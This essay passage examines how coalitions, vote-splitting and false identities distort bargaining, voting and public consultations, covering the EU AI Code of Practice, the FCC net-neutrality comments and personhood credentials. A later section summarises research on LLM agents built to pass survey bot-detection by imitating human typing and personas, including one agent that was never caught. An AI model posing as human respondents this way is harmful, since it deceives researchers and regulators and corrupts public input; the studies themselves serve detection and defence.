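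In an earlier version, every coalition had the same chance in the draw. The 2005 version makes the chance proportional to the coalition's size, so a person is as likely to make the final proposal inside a coalition as outside one. This removes the paradox when three people divide one unit. The union of two gets 2/3, so each member gets 1/3, the same as they would have separately.

Vidal-Puga compares the two rules using a three-person economy from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. Alone, the first two players can each achieve 1 and the third can achieve about 2.69. The first two can achieve 2.5 as a pair, either of them can achieve 3.875 with the third, and all three can achieve about 5.19. In a second version, the players have different information and no incentive to share it honestly, so the first two can achieve only 2 as a pair.

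| Payoffs | All three separate | First two joined, equal chances for each coalition | First two joined, chances proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete information** | 1.219 each for the first two, 2.750 for the third | 1.250 each, 2.688 | 1.250 each, 2.688 |
| **Differential information** | 1.135 each for the first two, 2.917 for the third | 1.125 each, 2.938 | 1.167 each, 2.854 |

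With complete information, joining helps the pair under both rules. This is possible because a group smaller than the whole can gain something here, unlike in pure bargaining, where only the whole group can achieve more than its members already have. The third player can profit from dealing with one of the others at a time, and a union prevents that. The two rules give identical results because the pair's 2.5 and the third player's 2.69 already add up to everything the three can achieve together, which leaves the pair and the third player nothing to divide.

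With differential information, they have another 0.5 to divide. The pair gets half of it under equal chances, which isn't quite enough to make joining worthwhile. Under proportional chances, the pair gets two-thirds, and each member gains about 0.03 by joining.

The repair has a drawback, which Vidal-Puga illustrates. Suppose two people can divide one unit if they agree, and a third person has nothing to contribute. If the third person stays out, the first two get 1/2 each. If the third joins the second, the first person gets 1/3, the second gets 7/12 and the third gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this result by citing Hart and Kurz's remark that having to check with one's spouse can strengthen one's position, because the other side then has two people to convince. But the rule would reward the second person for bringing along anyone at all, though the remark may be true of spouses. With nine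 companions who contributed nothing, the second person's coalition would get 10/11.

Equal chances for each coalition and chances proportional to size are two points on a scale. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, with α ≥ 0. If we use this power as the group's exponent in the Nash product, a pair facing one outsider gets 2^α/(2^α + 1) of the money. Each member of the pair gets 1/4 when α is 0, 1/3 when α is 1, and 2/5 when α is 2. People do better apart if α is below 1 and better together if it is above 1, so only α = 1 leaves them with no reason to merge or split. However, setting α to 1 makes a group's power proportional to its number of members, which gives groups a reason to invent more.

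The majority a group needs to approve a deal may matter more than the group's size. *Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, models two groups that bargain over a fixed amount, where each group must ratify the deal by its own supermajority. A group's total share rises with the size of the majority it requires and doesn't depend on how many members it has. A coalition that needs broader agreement among its members can therefore get more from outsiders. This fits the remark about spouses better than headcount does, because what matters there is that the other side has to win over another person.

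### Dividing a block of votes

In the examples so far, people gained or lost because regrouping changed their total weight. In voting, regrouping can change a party's power even when its total weight stays the same.

The Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's power as the probability that she is pivotal when voters support a motion one at a time, in a random order. The pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the number needed to pass. Suppose three shareholders have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs all 4 votes. The last voter is always pivotal, so each shareholder has a power of 1/3. If the first shareholder divides her votes equally between two companies she owns, there are four voters with a power of 1/4 each, and her companies have a combined power of 1/2.

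If the quota is 3, the first shareholder is pivotal unless she comes first in the order, so her power is 2/3. Splitting lowers it to 1/2. The two companies are exact clones with the same total weight as before, but splitting raises her power by half under one quota and lowers it by a quarter under the other.

Splitting her votes doesn't change the outcome of any motion if her two companies always vote the same way, since a motion still gets both of her votes or neither. The rule for passing motions is split-invariant. But if rewards follow the index, the split could change how much she gets in return for her support. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, draw the same distinction for political parties. The halves of a divided party may go on voting as a bloc, but the division can affect how much money or favourable regulation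 they obtain for their causes.

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, examine this kind of splitting in detail. They also use the Banzhaf index, which is based on the number of losing coalitions that each voter would turn into winning ones by joining. A voter's index is her share of all such cases. The next table covers three voters with two votes each, one of whom splits into two voters with one vote each.

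| Quota | Power before the split, on either index | Shapley–Shubik power after | Banzhaf power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Splitting a voter in two can lower its power on one index and raise it on the other. If one voter has two votes, four others have one each, and the quota is 5, splitting the larger voter into two single-vote voters lowers its combined Shapley–Shubik index from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises its combined Banzhaf index from 5/17 to 1/3. To tell whether splitting helps, we first need to know which index, if either, describes how the parties actually share the benefits.

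### How much a split can gain or lose

Aziz and colleagues prove limits on how much power a voter can gain or lose by splitting into two. If there are n voters before the split, her Shapley–Shubik index can rise by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1) and fall by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2. In a committee of 20, she could therefore almost double her power or lose more than nine-tenths of it. The shareholder in the example with a quota of 4 achieved the largest possible gain for three voters, a factor of 3/2. The Banzhaf index can at most double. It can't fall by more than a factor of n, but Aziz and colleagues don't know whether a loss that large is possible. In their worst example, it falls by a factor of about √(n/2π) when n is large.

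Splitting further can undo the gain. Suppose two voters have five votes each and the quota is 6, so each has a power of 1/2. If one of them splits into two, the two new voters and the voter who didn't split each have 1/3, so the one who split now has 2/3 in total. If she instead splits into five voters with one vote each, her total power falls to 1/6.

To exploit this, a voter has to work out which splits would help her. Aziz and colleagues proved that determining whether any beneficial split exists is NP-hard on either index, even if she can only divide her votes into two equal halves. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method for solving every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. For the Shapley–Shubik index, Rey and Rothe later showed that the problem is complete for the class PP, which contains all of NP and is probably harder.

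Such results concern the worst cases, however, and Aziz and colleagues don't think they offer much protection. If the votes are whole numbers of modest size and the voter uses a fixed number of identities, she can try every split. They tested this on random games with between 5 and 24 voters, approximating the power indices by sampling. Trying every two-way split found a beneficial one in over 95.5% of the games on the Shapley–Shubik index and over 92.5% on the Banzhaf index. Most individual splits were harmful, though, and on the Shapley–Shubik index fewer than 40% helped under any of the settings. So a voter can usually find a split that increases her power, but she needs to calculate which one, because a split chosen without calculation will probably reduce it.

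The 95.5% figure may be too high for real committees. Aziz and colleagues drew the quota at random between zero and the total number of votes, whereas most committees use a simple majority or something like two-thirds. They also assumed that the voter knew everyone else's votes and that nobody else split in response.

Gafni and colleagues study large voters who can split into many pieces. If there is one large voter and everyone else has a single vote, she can split into single votes too, which makes all the voters identical and her power equal to her share of the votes. On the Shapley–Shubik index, this is always at least half of what the best split would give her, whereas her power may be far below her share if she doesn't split. Splitting into single votes is therefore a safe option that needs no calculation. The other voters have some protection as well, because large voters as a group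 can never have more than twice their proportional share on this index, however they split. The Banzhaf index has no such limit.

Merging can also weaken voters. When a decision needs every voter's agreement, all voters have equal power, so if two of three voters merge, their combined power falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as in the joint-bargaining paradox. Under other quotas, merging can increase their combined power, and Aziz and colleagues prove that determining whether it does is also NP-hard.

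### Seats in the drafting of the EU code

Companies and campaign groups that help write rules for AI can also take part separately, jointly or both. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how providers can meet these duties. Following the code is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance.

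The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited organisations and experts to join the Plenary, the forum that would discuss the drafts. Organisations had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, and the other conditions depended on the category.

| Category | Main conditions for taking part |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | Existing or planned operations in the EU |
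| Companies that build on such models, and other industry organisations such as associations | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and a legitimate interest in the code |
| Academics, other independent experts and related organisations | Relevant expertise, with no EU presence necessary |
| Other stakeholder organisations, such as civil society groups and organisations of copyright holders | Presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represent an affected group |

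The AI Office therefore counted participants in several ways. Academics took part as individuals rather than on behalf of their universities, so two professors from one department could each have a seat. A company that provided a model, or built a product on one, could have its own seat. But a single copyright holder that didn't represent a wider group couldn't have one, and the AI Office encouraged it to coordinate with an organisation that represented its interests.

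The call has no rule about companies that take part both directly and through a trade association, so a company with its own seat could belong to an association that also has one. That wouldn't necessarily be splitting, because associations also speak for members that have no seat, and their positions are often compromises that no single member would have chosen. An association's seat would amount to a second seat for one company only if that company controlled what the association said, which membership alone doesn't establish.

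### Comments instead of votes

The voting results apply to the code only loosely, because participants didn't vote on the text. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, and participants could join any number of them. Participants commented in meetings or in writing, and the chairs turned their comments into successive drafts. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would then assess whether the code was adequate, and the Commission could approve it.

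Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. By the end, the process had involved more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to three drafts, according to a closing message to participants on the website of CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. One response from every stakeholder to each draft would have made about 4,200, so many participants evidently lacked the time or inclination to take part fully.

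There was no formula for combining these comments, so nobody can calculate how much influence a second seat added. A chair looking for good arguments would learn nothing from the tenth copy of the same comment. But the number of people who raise a concern is also some evidence of how serious it is, and a chair with hundreds of submissions to read might well give weight to repetition. Whoever summarises the comments then has to decide which ones count as the same.

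Besides their seats in the Plenary, model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. The AI Office said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. The first workshop, in October 2024, was held under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give everyone in the Plenary high-level minutes. A civil society group couldn't have gained the same access by splitting into ten, because the workshops were reserved for model providers.

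Providers also had a better alternative to agreement. The call allowed them to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and at the closing meeting they could say whether they would use the code. A code that every large provider refused to sign would have achieved little, so the possibility of refusal gave providers influence over the text, however many seats they had. Campaign groups lacked this influence because the code was not theirs to sign. The providers' influence had limits, though, because the Commission could issue common rules if the code proved inadequate.

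### What critics and organisers said

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the process as inclusive and transparent. Critics have mostly disputed how much access different participants had, rather than how many seats. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued in a joint report that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). They also found that civil society groups and smaller stakeholders could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end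 of the process.

These judgements come from campaigners and commentators with a position on the code, although the provider workshops, at least, are a matter of public record. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups complained of privileged access for American companies, while others praised the inclusiveness of the process but found its speed and technical demands a barrier. A small organisation with one overstretched policy officer would gain very little from a second seat.

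Another complaint was that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory was among the groups preparing to take this to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The allegation doesn't imply that any company held extra seats, but it is relevant to how participants are counted, because the AI Office's call had said that contractors might help with tasks such as consolidating participants' input. Whoever does that has some control over whether ten similar comments reach the chairs as ten comments or as one.

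Participants could also speak jointly. In April 2025, civil society participants sent the Commission a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, and risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, into an appendix of voluntary measures. None of them lost a seat by signing. The joint-bargaining paradox arises only when people who unite must give up their individual rights to talk, and in the EU process neither campaigners nor companies had to.

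### National votes on standards

Technical standards may eventually matter more than the code. Once the EU accepts a harmonised standard as covering the relevant duties, a provider that complies with it is presumed to meet the law. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, develop AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21.

The committee has a different list of claimants. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, and these bodies cast the formal votes on a finished standard. Larger countries' votes count for more. Companies, universities and other organisations mainly contribute through experts whom the national bodies nominate. European associations that represent consumers, workers or small businesses can join the discussions but have no formal vote.

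A company can't add to a country's votes by registering a subsidiary there, but it could have employees on several national committees, each of which helps decide how its country votes. A multinational with offices in ten countries is much better placed to do this than a charity with one office. Showing that a company had gained influence this way would require evidence about who nominated and employed the experts on those committees.

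## False names in open consultations

A company that wants more influence over a European standard has to employ people on several national committees, but in an open online consultation it may need only a list of names. The best-documented case is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery.

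### The net-neutrality docket

The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021, the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Who produced the fake comments | Position on repeal | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America, an industry group | For | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against | More than 7.7 million |
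| Unknown | Against | More than 1.6 million |

That leaves about four million genuine comments, fewer than one in five.

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The money went to lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Law & Crime, about 80% of the comments were supposed to come from marketing offers, in which people would give their details in return for something like discounted children's films. An invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality would appear next to the offer, but in practice the firms invented people's consent.

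BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes what investigators found about how one advertising company had done this. The company claimed that its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from breached data posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest from records it had supplied for a different FCC consultation a year earlier. One of the campaign's other supposed supporters had been dead for seven years.

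The industry also filed comments under its own name, so the fake commenters were Sybil identities. But their names belonged to real people, so most of them would have passed an FCC check that only confirmed each commenter existed.

The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. They had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, producing over a million comments for federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions.

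It isn't clear how much the fake comments mattered. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the reaction to such comments overwrought and argues that it rests on a misconception about this kind of consultation. An agency that asks for comments isn't holding a vote. The FCC repealed the rules even though about 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal and 8.5 million supported it, which fits this view. But the industry evidently thought a large number of comments would help. According to its internal documents, the comments could give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", and one executive wanted him to be able to talk about how many people supported his position.

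### Suspicious comments since then

Nobody seems to have documented false names on a similar scale in a consultation on AI. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an agency may not notice false names unless someone investigates. In the FCC's case, the Attorney General's report appeared more than three years after the decision.

Consultations on other subjects have also drawn suspicious comments. In 2025, an air quality agency in Southern California proposed a rule to encourage people to buy heat pumps instead of gas heaters. The agency received 20,000 comments opposing the rule, many more than usual, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). It contacted about 175 of the senders, Planning Magazine reports. Five replied, and three said they hadn't sent a comment. That is far too few replies to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments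 were fake, and the agency did not conclude that AI had written them.

In Washington State, organisers counted 37,824 sign-ins under duplicate names against a proposed tax on the rich, with some names entered 50 to 100 times. Entering one name 100 times doesn't require AI, and a capable language model could easily have invented 100 different names, but the headline of Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* attributes the sign-ins to AI.

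In *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, Wallsten ran comments from recent FCC dockets through software that detects AI-written text and reached the conclusion in his title. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether the names were false, because a genuine citizen might ask a chatbot to draft her comment, and someone with 100 false names might write every comment by hand.

### Why it is hard to ignore false names and still count people

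The computer scientist John Douceur wrote the standard treatment of the Sybil problem in 2002. He showed that a network can't rule out Sybil identities without a central authority to certify who is who, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources. Without one, the remaining hope is an aggregation rule under which extra identities don't help the person using them. Conitzer and colleagues trace this idea, called false-name-proofness, to work by Makoto Yokoo and others in the early 2000s. They note that it matters for internet votes but not for a meeting where people vote by raising their hands.

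Yokoo studied auctions, where false names can be very profitable. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two items, and each winner pays only what her bid costs the other bidders. One bidder offers $100 for the pair. A second values the pair at $80, so she should lose. Instead, she registers under two names and bids $100 for a different item under each. She wins both items because her bids total $200. Without one of her two bids, the winning bids among the rest would still total $100, the same as they do with it, so she pays nothing under either name.

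A rule can be safe against lying and still be vulnerable to false names. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. If the developer takes the average, the first evaluator can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. If the developer takes the median, she can't gain by misreporting, because the median is 6 whatever she reports. But if she opens two more accounts and gives a 3 from each, the ratings are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3. Taking the lowest rating would be false-name-proof, but then one harsh evaluator could outweigh any number of others.

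Something similar happens with voting rules in general. A rule satisfies participation if nobody ever does better by staying at home. Suppose people vote on two options, A and B, and let P(a, b) be A's chance of winning with a votes against b. If one of A's supporters votes again under a false name, A's chance becomes P(a + 1, b). False-name-proofness requires that this doesn't help her, so

P(a + 1, b) ≤ P(a, b).

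Now suppose the extra vote comes from a new and genuine supporter of A. Participation requires that her vote doesn't hurt her, so

P(a + 1, b) ≥ P(a, b).

If nobody can tell the two cases apart, both conditions must hold, so once A has one supporter, further votes for it can't change its chance of winning. The same is true of B. A rule that treats the options alike must therefore toss a fair coin whenever both have support, even if A leads by a million votes to one.

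In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer works out what this means for any number of options. He calls a rule anonymity-proof if it satisfies both conditions, and neutral if it treats all options alike. Every rule that is both anonymity-proof and neutral has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses between them by coin toss, unless all voters prefer the same one, in which case that option wins.

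Suppose a million people vote on three options, A, B and C, and the fixed probability is zero. Everyone ranks C last, and all but one prefer A to B. The one dissenter is enough to force a coin toss between A and B, so each wins half the time. If she moves C from last place to first, the voters no longer agree about any pair, and each option has a one-third chance of winning.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that no neutral rule without a lottery can meet both conditions if voters can have any strict ranking of the options. A rule can still meet them by favouring one option. For example, it might adopt a proposal only if everyone who votes supports it, but this gives every participant a veto.

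Bonifacio and Fioravanti also find a more hopeful case, where people choose a set of items and whether someone wants one item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. Here a rule can satisfy both conditions while treating all the items alike. One such rule includes every item that at least one person wants. In a consultation on principles for an AI system, the final document would then contain every principle that anybody had asked for. Using false names to add support for a principle would make no difference, but neither would support from more real people.

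### Making extra names expensive

These results assume that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) consider what happens if extra votes have a cost.

Suppose an extra name costs a voter 1% of what a certain win for her option would be worth to her. An extra vote can then raise the option's chance of winning by one percentage point without making a false name worthwhile. A rule could give the leading option a 50% chance plus one point for each vote in its lead, so a lead of 50 votes would guarantee a win. An option with 52% support would lead by four votes among 100 voters and have a 54% chance, but among 10,000 voters it would lead by 400 and be certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that, with two options, the probability that their best rule selects the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

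But people can share the cost. If 6,000 supporters of an option split the cost of one extra name, each pays 1/6,000 of it, and all of them benefit from the vote. To deter this, the rule has to make each extra vote worth much less. With the same 1% cost, an option with 6,000 supporters against 4,000 could then have only about a 50.4% chance of winning. Wagman and Conitzer likewise find that the best rule that is safe against cost-sharing has a relatively low probability of selecting the majority's choice, even in a large population.

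Several large companies with a common interest shared the cost of the broadband campaign. Fifty cents per comment might deter someone acting alone, but a group like this can easily afford it. A fee high enough to deter the companies would also keep out most ordinary citizens.

### Favouring the status quo

A consultation can also tolerate some false names by making change harder. Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon studied votes between a single proposal and the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) explains the two guarantees they asked for. Safety means that Sybils, or false identities, can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. Liveness means that the genuine voters can change it against the will of the Sybils.

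Let σ be the largest share of the votes that Sybil identities might cast, and suppose a proposal needs more than 1/2 + τ of all votes to pass. According to the theorem, as *Safe Voting* (2020) states it, the Sybils can't force a change if everyone votes and σ ≤ 2τ. The reason is simple. If no more than half of the genuine voters support a proposal, then even with every Sybil vote it gets at most

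(1 − σ)/2 + σ = 1/2 + σ/2

of the total, which isn't enough. The next table shows the lowest safe threshold, and how much genuine support a proposal needs if every Sybil opposes it.

| Sybil share of votes | Share of all votes a proposal must exceed | Genuine support needed if all Sybils oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | More than 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | More than 55% |
| 10% | 55% | More than 61% |
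| 20% | 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | 65% | More than 92% |
| One third | Two thirds | Impossible |

Genuine voters can no longer change anything once the share of fake identities (Sybils) reaches one third. About 82% of the comments in the FCC's docket were fake, so no threshold would have helped.

The theorem also assumes that everybody votes. If Sybils make up 10% of the electorate but half of the genuine voters don't vote, the Sybils cast 18% of the votes. The threshold then has to rise from 55% to 59% just to protect the genuine voters who took part.

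This approach avoids the impossibility results by giving up strict false-name-proofness. One more false name can still decide a close vote. The approach guarantees only that Sybils can't overturn the status quo when most genuine voters want to keep it, so someone who wants to block a proposal still has a strong incentive to invent names. In a consultation on AI, the status quo may be whatever a developer already does, and a supermajority rule would protect the developer from its critics as well as from impostors. Somebody also has to estimate the Sybil share, which is difficult when 175 emails get only five replies.

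### Quadratic voting

Some rules make false names more valuable. One is quadratic voting, the budget scheme that favoured a divided deontology in the vote between moral theories. Casting v votes on an issue takes v² credits, so a voter's first vote takes one credit and her tenth takes 19. She can show that she cares strongly about the issue, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last.

A budget of B credits buys √B votes on one issue. If someone divides the same budget among k identities, each has B/k credits and buys √(B/k) votes, for a total of

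k × √(B/k) = √(kB).

People can do even better if every new account comes with a full budget of its own.

| Identities | Votes from 100 credits shared among them | Votes if each gets 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first kind of split keeps the total weight the same but still multiplies the votes by √k. Under a rule with one vote per credit, it would add no votes.

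Charging for a second identity would prevent this only if the charge were at least half of the person's budget. Suppose someone has 100 credits and a second identity costs 40. She can put 30 of the remaining 60 behind each name, which buys about 11 votes in total instead of ten.

### Synthetic respondents

Language models make it much cheaper to write convincing responses under each false name. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to fill in online surveys. It used OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the agent received a persona with an age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers one key at a time with plausible mistakes.

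Westwood gave the agent 20 standard questions for catching bots and careless people, 300 times each. It failed ten of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Other tests use tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for a person, such as reciting the Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of these, usually claiming not to know.

A single instruction could steer the agent's answers. By default, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials. When Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative towards China, the figure fell to 11.7%. When he told it to favour one party, it changed its voting intention but still reported its persona's original party, which would make the bias harder to spot.

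Westwood then calculated how many biased responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. It would have taken between 10 and 52, or at most about 3% of a typical sample. Between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader's advantage outside the margin of error. These polls were close, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also have to create accounts and get them selected for the survey. He thinks surveys that recruit people by randomly chosen phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

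In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger. They distinguish between people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that live undetected on a survey platform. They say Westwood demonstrated the second, but that the third is much harder because platforms check devices and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. They also criticise him for withholding his code. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. Even so, their distinction is a good one, and it matters here because someone who gets help from a chatbot is still only one person.

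In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary commercial agents often failed. These included instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and checks on typing patterns. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which the researchers reached through another company.

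Not all of these failures came from AI agents, since a person who pastes in text can fail too. In a pilot study for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The suspicious responses still affected results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people surveyed in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses.

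Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents to evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, and the finished agent was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money.

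That is reassuring about people who want the dollar, but less so about people who want to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses that would have flipped one of Westwood's polls would cost about $324, plus the cost of the accounts. An open consultation usually has fewer defences than a survey platform, because anyone can take part without being selected or having a history of earlier answers. Recruited panels, which some developers have used to write public constitutions for AI, avoid part of the problem by choosing who takes part, but those recruited online may still contain synthetic respondents.

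There is much less evidence about AI personas that work together. Westwood calculated how a group of biased responses would affect a poll but didn't test a group of agents in a live one, and Zhang and colleagues tested responses one at a time.

### Personhood credentials

Organizers who can't tell how many people are behind a set of names could check that each participant is a real person without asking who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets its holder prove she is a real person without revealing anything else about herself. The paper's authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft.

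In this system, a person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government that offers one credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that she is a person and that it hasn't already given her a credential. Later, when a website asks for proof, she uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that she has a valid credential without revealing it. The website knows her only by a pseudonym that it can't connect to her activity elsewhere, even with the issuer's help. If she tries to sign up again with the same credential, the website can detect it.

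The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. Requiring a credential would have stopped the Californian who sent 7.7 million comments. It would also have stopped the advertising company, because a stolen list of names and addresses wouldn't have included credentials.

But a credential doesn't show that its holder wrote the comment or believes it. The lead generators were supposed to find people who would support a campaign in exchange for a small reward, and they could have done this honestly even if every commenter had needed a credential. At $5 each, the broadband industry's $4.2 million would have bought 840,000 comments, all from real and distinct people. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular checks, to limit theft and transfer, but this doesn't stop a holder from using her own credential for someone else's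 purposes.

The limit is also one credential per person per issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access and people can choose one they trust. But if a consultation accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may be able to take part three times. Suppose 5% of participants do this and everyone else takes part once. The extra identities then make up about 9% of the total, and a proposal would need about 54.5% of the votes to ensure that they didn't decide the result. Credentials would at least make a supermajority rule practical, because they limit how many identities a person can have. Without any limit, the Sybil share can be as high as it was in the FCC's docket.

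Adler and colleagues identify four risks that designers would have to manage: unequal access, damage to free expression, too much power for issuers and websites, and attacks or mistakes. Unequal access seems the most serious for consultations. A credential based on tax numbers would exclude people without one, including many migrants, and a national scheme would exclude people abroad whom an AI system also affects. Leaving these people out would make a consultation less representative of the affected population, even though it would count its participants more accurately.

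The objection about free expression depends partly on whether people trust the issuer. To issue only one credential per person, the issuer has to keep some record of who already has one, although Adler and colleagues want it to store as little as possible. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, someone who wants to criticise her government may not believe that a credential from that government is anonymous, and may decide not to comment. Adler and colleagues reply that if AI-driven deception overwhelms online services, institutions may start demanding people's legal identities, which would give critics even less protection.

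## Opinion groups drawn by an algorithm

Even when organisers know that every participant is one real person, they must still decide how to count them. Many sort participants into groups and look for statements that every group accepts, so that a large majority can't outvote everyone else. The groups then become claimants themselves, and the result can depend on where the boundaries between them lie.

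The best-known example in AI is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They asked members of the American public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. An algorithm divided the participants into two groups, and the organisations used this division to decide which principles had done best. They then trained a language model on those principles.

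### A constitution from the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because they relied on the company's demographic tools. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

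Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote 30 times before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles couldn't change, such as whether the model knew about current events.

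Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers' chart shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other. The total of 1,094 is 92 more than the researchers say they recruited. Polis may have counted some people twice. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) explains that Polis normally recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears her cookies can become two participants.

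Huang and colleagues ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas as well, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

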